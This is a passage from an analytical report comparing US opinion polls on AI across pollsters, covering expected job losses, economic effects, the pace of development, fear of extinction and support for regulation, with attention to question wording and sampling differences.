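The statement in the Yahoo poll also combined two claims. Nearly everyone can accept that AI will keep improving, so some people may have been responding mainly to that part. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The weekly poll of May 29–June 1, 2026 included five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reported majority agreement with most of them. This tendency has limits, since most people did not agree that superintelligence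 would kill everyone.

The two predictions in the Yahoo poll are compatible. AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, for example by helping someone build a terrible weapon. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 44% of Americans were very concerned about AI leading to harmful weapons.

### Jobs in people's own industries, and regulation

YouGov has also asked employed people whether AI will increase or decrease the number of jobs in their own industry. The share expecting a decrease was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. If each survey included about 500 workers, changes of up to 8 points could usually be due to chance, so both the fall and the partial rebound look real.

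The June 2025 figure is still suspicious, because nothing similar happened on related questions. The share of workers concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. It would be odd for so many workers to become more hopeful about their industry without feeling any safer themselves. A change in the questionnaire could have caused the dip, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that job fears were falling.

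In the March 2024 survey, 68% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Republicans were still the more pessimistic party in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency, which fits the idea that the party reversal described earlier came with the change of president.

YouGov's separate surveys track opinion on regulation over time, which the weekly poll does not. The share wanting AI to be somewhat or much more regulated rose from 67% in March 2024 to 71% in March 2025 and 75% in spring 2026, while "not sure" fell from 19% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, support for more regulation was 83%, 83% and 85%. The rise seems to have come mostly from more people forming an opinion, usually in favor of more regulation, with hardly anyone switching from opposition to support.

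However, the gap between the parties widened. In March 2024, 71% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted more regulation. A year later, 83% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans did, a gap too large to be due to chance. The 2026 survey added a question on whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws; 31% were in favor, 40% were opposed and 30% were not sure.

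## How the results compare with other pollsters' findings

Apart from Rethink Priorities' poll, every result so far comes from YouGov's panel, so any bias in who joins it could affect them all. Polls by other firms offer a check, especially those that use probability samples.

### The expected effect on jobs

Pew Research Center (2026), which recruits its panel by random sampling, asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. The share answering "fewer" rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

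Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a phone poll of randomly dialed numbers, found that 56% of adults thought advances in AI would reduce job opportunities. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac's poll of the same title (2026) found that 70% did.

Gallup asks how AI will affect the number of jobs over the next 10 years. In May 2023, 75% expected a decrease (Marken and Nicola, 2023, *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*). *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) put the share at 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026, when Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults. Gallup recruits the panel through random phone numbers and addresses, according to Bentley University (2024), its partner in the survey.

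In the CBS News (2026) poll, 65% of respondents expected fewer jobs. The poll used YouGov's own panel, so comparing it with the Economist/YouGov poll tests the effect of question wording more than that of sampling.

| Poll | Sample | Time frame | "Not sure" offered? | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 8–15, 2023 | 5,458, probability | 10 years | Apparently not | 75% | 6% |
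| Pew, August 12–18, 2024 | Probability | 20 years | Yes | 64% | 5% |
| Quinnipiac, April 3–7, 2025 | 1,562, probability | None | No | 56% | 13% |
| Weekly poll, September 5–8, 2025 | 1,644, opt-in | None | Yes | 64% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397, probability | None | No | 70% | 7% |
| Gallup, May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270, probability | 10 years | Apparently not | 79% | 6% |
| CBS News, May 13–15, 2026 | 2,064, opt-in | None | No | 65% | 18% |
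| Pew, June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488, probability | 20 years | Yes | 71% | 5% |

All eight results, including the six from probability samples, show a majority expecting fewer jobs, so that finding doesn't depend on YouGov's panel. The size of the majority is less consistent, ranging from 56% to 79%.

The CBS News poll asked almost the same question as the weekly poll but without a "not sure" option, so comparing the two shows what that option does. Without it, "fewer jobs" barely moved from 64%, while "more jobs" rose from 8% to 18% and "no effect" from 9% to 17%. If people who were unsure had divided like everyone else, "fewer jobs" would have risen to 79%. The polls were eight months apart, but the weekly poll had found no change by February, so a real shift in opinion is unlikely. People without a firm view seem to pick one of the less gloomy answers when they have to choose. Dropping the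 unsure and recalculating the percentages, a common way to compare polls, would therefore have overstated "fewer jobs" by 14 points.

The share of optimists depends especially on which answers a poll offers. In Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), an online survey of 1,542 adults that July, respondents had to say whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates or eliminate more than it creates. A third said it would create more, about four times the share who expected more jobs in the weekly poll. The other 67% were close to the 64% who expected fewer jobs in the weekly poll.

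The time frame may matter too. Gallup's 79% was 14 points above the CBS News figure from a few days later, although neither poll seems to have had a "not sure" option. Gallup asked about the next 10 years, while CBS News set no date, and someone who sees no effect on jobs yet could easily expect one within 10 years. But the panels may also differ, and none of these polls varied the time frame alone, so the size of each effect is unknown.

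### Trends, age and party

Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found job pessimism rising, and Quinnipiac's 14-point increase is about three times what chance would normally produce. The weekly Economist/YouGov figures hardly changed between September 2025 and February 2026. The other pollsters' earlier readings were all taken before that September, so the results are consistent if most of the rise came before then. The weekly figures are therefore not evidence that job fears have been stable since 2024.

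Other pollsters' results also cast doubt on a larger rise in YouGov's data, from 45% expecting fewer jobs in January 2023 to 64% in September 2025. Gallup's figure was about the same in 2025 as in May 2023. The increase could have come between January and May 2023, but in the same week as YouGov's January survey, Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 adults by phone and found that 73% thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. A change in question wording explains most of the 19-point rise better than a change in opinion does.

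Americans' expectations about jobs worsened after 2024 even though their general concern about AI barely changed. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

YouGov's panel and the probability samples differ most in their results for young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) describes a change that Gallup and Quinnipiac also found.

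| Adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 61% (August 2024) | 73% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | 62% (2025) | 75% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac (born 1997 or later) | 61% (April 2025) | 81% (March 2026) |
| YouGov's panel | 58% (weekly poll, September 2025) | 57% (CBS News, May 2026) |

A gap of at least 16 points in 2026 is too large to be due to chance. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people are less pessimistic because they know AI better. That doesn't fit Quinnipiac's results, in which the youngest generation felt it knew the most about AI and was also the most pessimistic about jobs.

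The young people on YouGov's panel may be unusually comfortable with technology, which could explain the difference. Careless answers would have a similar effect, because people who click at random choose each option about equally often, making a lopsided opinion look more balanced. Whatever the reason, YouGov's figures on what under-30s think about AI and jobs need more caution than its national ones.

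The party gap is much more consistent across pollsters. In the weekly poll, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs. The gap was 18 points in the CBS News poll, and 14 and then 17 points in Quinnipiac's two polls. The first Quinnipiac poll, in April 2025, also helps to date the parties' reversal. Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats in YouGov's March 2024 survey, but Democrats were more pessimistic by the time of the Quinnipiac poll, less than three months after Donald Trump returned to office. That timing is consistent with the theory that the change of president caused the reversal.

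Pollsters also agree that people worry less about their own jobs than about jobs nationally. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, less than half the share who expected fewer job opportunities overall. Quinnipiac's figure was up from 21% a year earlier, whereas YouGov's measure of workers' concern about losing their jobs, hours or pay stayed flat. CBS News (2025) found in early October 2025 that 46% expected AI to reduce jobs in their own field within about ten years, which is one more reason to distrust the 31% in YouGov's June 2025 survey.

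### The economy and the pace of development

The same CBS News poll illustrates how much answer options matter. It found that 57% thought AI would be bad for the economy and 25% thought it would be good. Less than four weeks earlier, the weekly poll had found clearly smaller shares for both answers, using the same panel. The weekly poll offered a middle answer and "not sure", while CBS News offered only "good", "bad" and "not impact the economy".

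*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 42% said AI hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all three polls, but whether they amount to a majority depends on the answer options.

The weekly poll's results on the pace of AI can be compared almost directly with those from a probability sample. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In the weekly poll of May 29–June 1, the first three figures were 65%, 22% and 1%. This suggests that YouGov's panel can come very close to a random sample when the questions and answer options match, at least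 for the country as a whole.

### How wording changes the fear of catastrophe

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans believed AI poses risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to a Reuters story that Daily Maverick (2023) reprinted. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 70% held this belief, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters.

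A person could believe that AI poses risks to humanity while thinking of unemployment, disinformation or war, but Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, took the 61% result to be about the survival of the species. A month earlier, YouGov had asked specifically about the end of the human race, and 46% were concerned. The 61% is best read as a measure of unease at a time when warnings about AI were all over the news.

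In January 2023, Monmouth asked more directly about the threat to human existence. It found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten human existence, up from 44% in 2015. Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", and Stein-Perlman (2023) suggested in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that this description might have frightened people. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the description can't explain the increase since 2015, when the question was the same.

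Worry in Monmouth's poll also rose with age, from 46% of adults under 35 to 61% of those 55 or over. YouGov found the opposite in April, with people under 30 twice as concerned as people 65 or over. Three months of news is very unlikely to explain the reversal. It probably comes from the wording or from differences between people who answer phone polls and people who join online panels, so neither poll alone is strong evidence of how fear of extinction varies with age.

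The lowest figures come from questions about likelihood and priorities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues.

"Don't care" goes too far, since a voter's third most important issue can still matter a good deal. But if 25% of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI among their top two issues, only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI that high. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Thinking extinction likely seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat AI as a political priority. Perhaps many were using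 "likely" loosely, as some seem to have done in YouGov's April 2023 poll.

No single percentage can represent the share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe. Pollsters consistently find that at least a substantial minority express this fear when asked. They find a majority only when they use broad wording such as "risks to humanity" or ask about worry.

### Regulation and the idea of a federal agency

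Monmouth's January 2023 poll also asked about a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices; 55% were in favor and 41% opposed. In the Economist/YouGov poll that May, 8% wanted no regulation. Evidently, far more people opposed this particular kind of agency than opposed regulation altogether.

| Poll | What people supported | All | Democrats | Republicans |
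|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | An agency like the FDA | 55% | 70% | 36% |
| Weekly poll, May 2023 | Some or heavy regulation | 72% | 79% | 73% |
| Vanderbilt, September 2023 | A federal agency | 62% | 76% | 54% |

The Vanderbilt figures come from a survey of 1,006 adults that SSRS conducted for VPA, a policy center at Vanderbilt University (VPA 2023). The survey's question left out Monmouth's comparison with the FDA, and Republican support was 18 points higher. Some Republicans may have objected to the FDA more than to regulating AI. Opinion could also have changed in the eight months between the polls, when AI was constantly in the news.

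In April 2023, Rethink Priorities used nearly the same FDA comparison as Monmouth and estimated support at 70%, with 21% opposed, so the comparison alone can't explain Monmouth's lower figure of 55%. Rethink Priorities' later date may have raised support, and so may its sample, which was recruited online, while Monmouth's was recruited by phone. All of these 2023 polls found more support than opposition, but they differ on the level of support among Republicans.

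More recent polls agree more closely. Quinnipiac asks whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The share saying it isn't rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. YouGov's separate surveys at about the same times found that 71% and then 75% wanted more regulation. The two pollsters use such different sampling methods that majority support for more regulation is unlikely to be a product of either method.

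Both polls also show a partisan divide. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little. The share of independents who thought so rose from 67% to 80% in a year, the largest change among the three groups.
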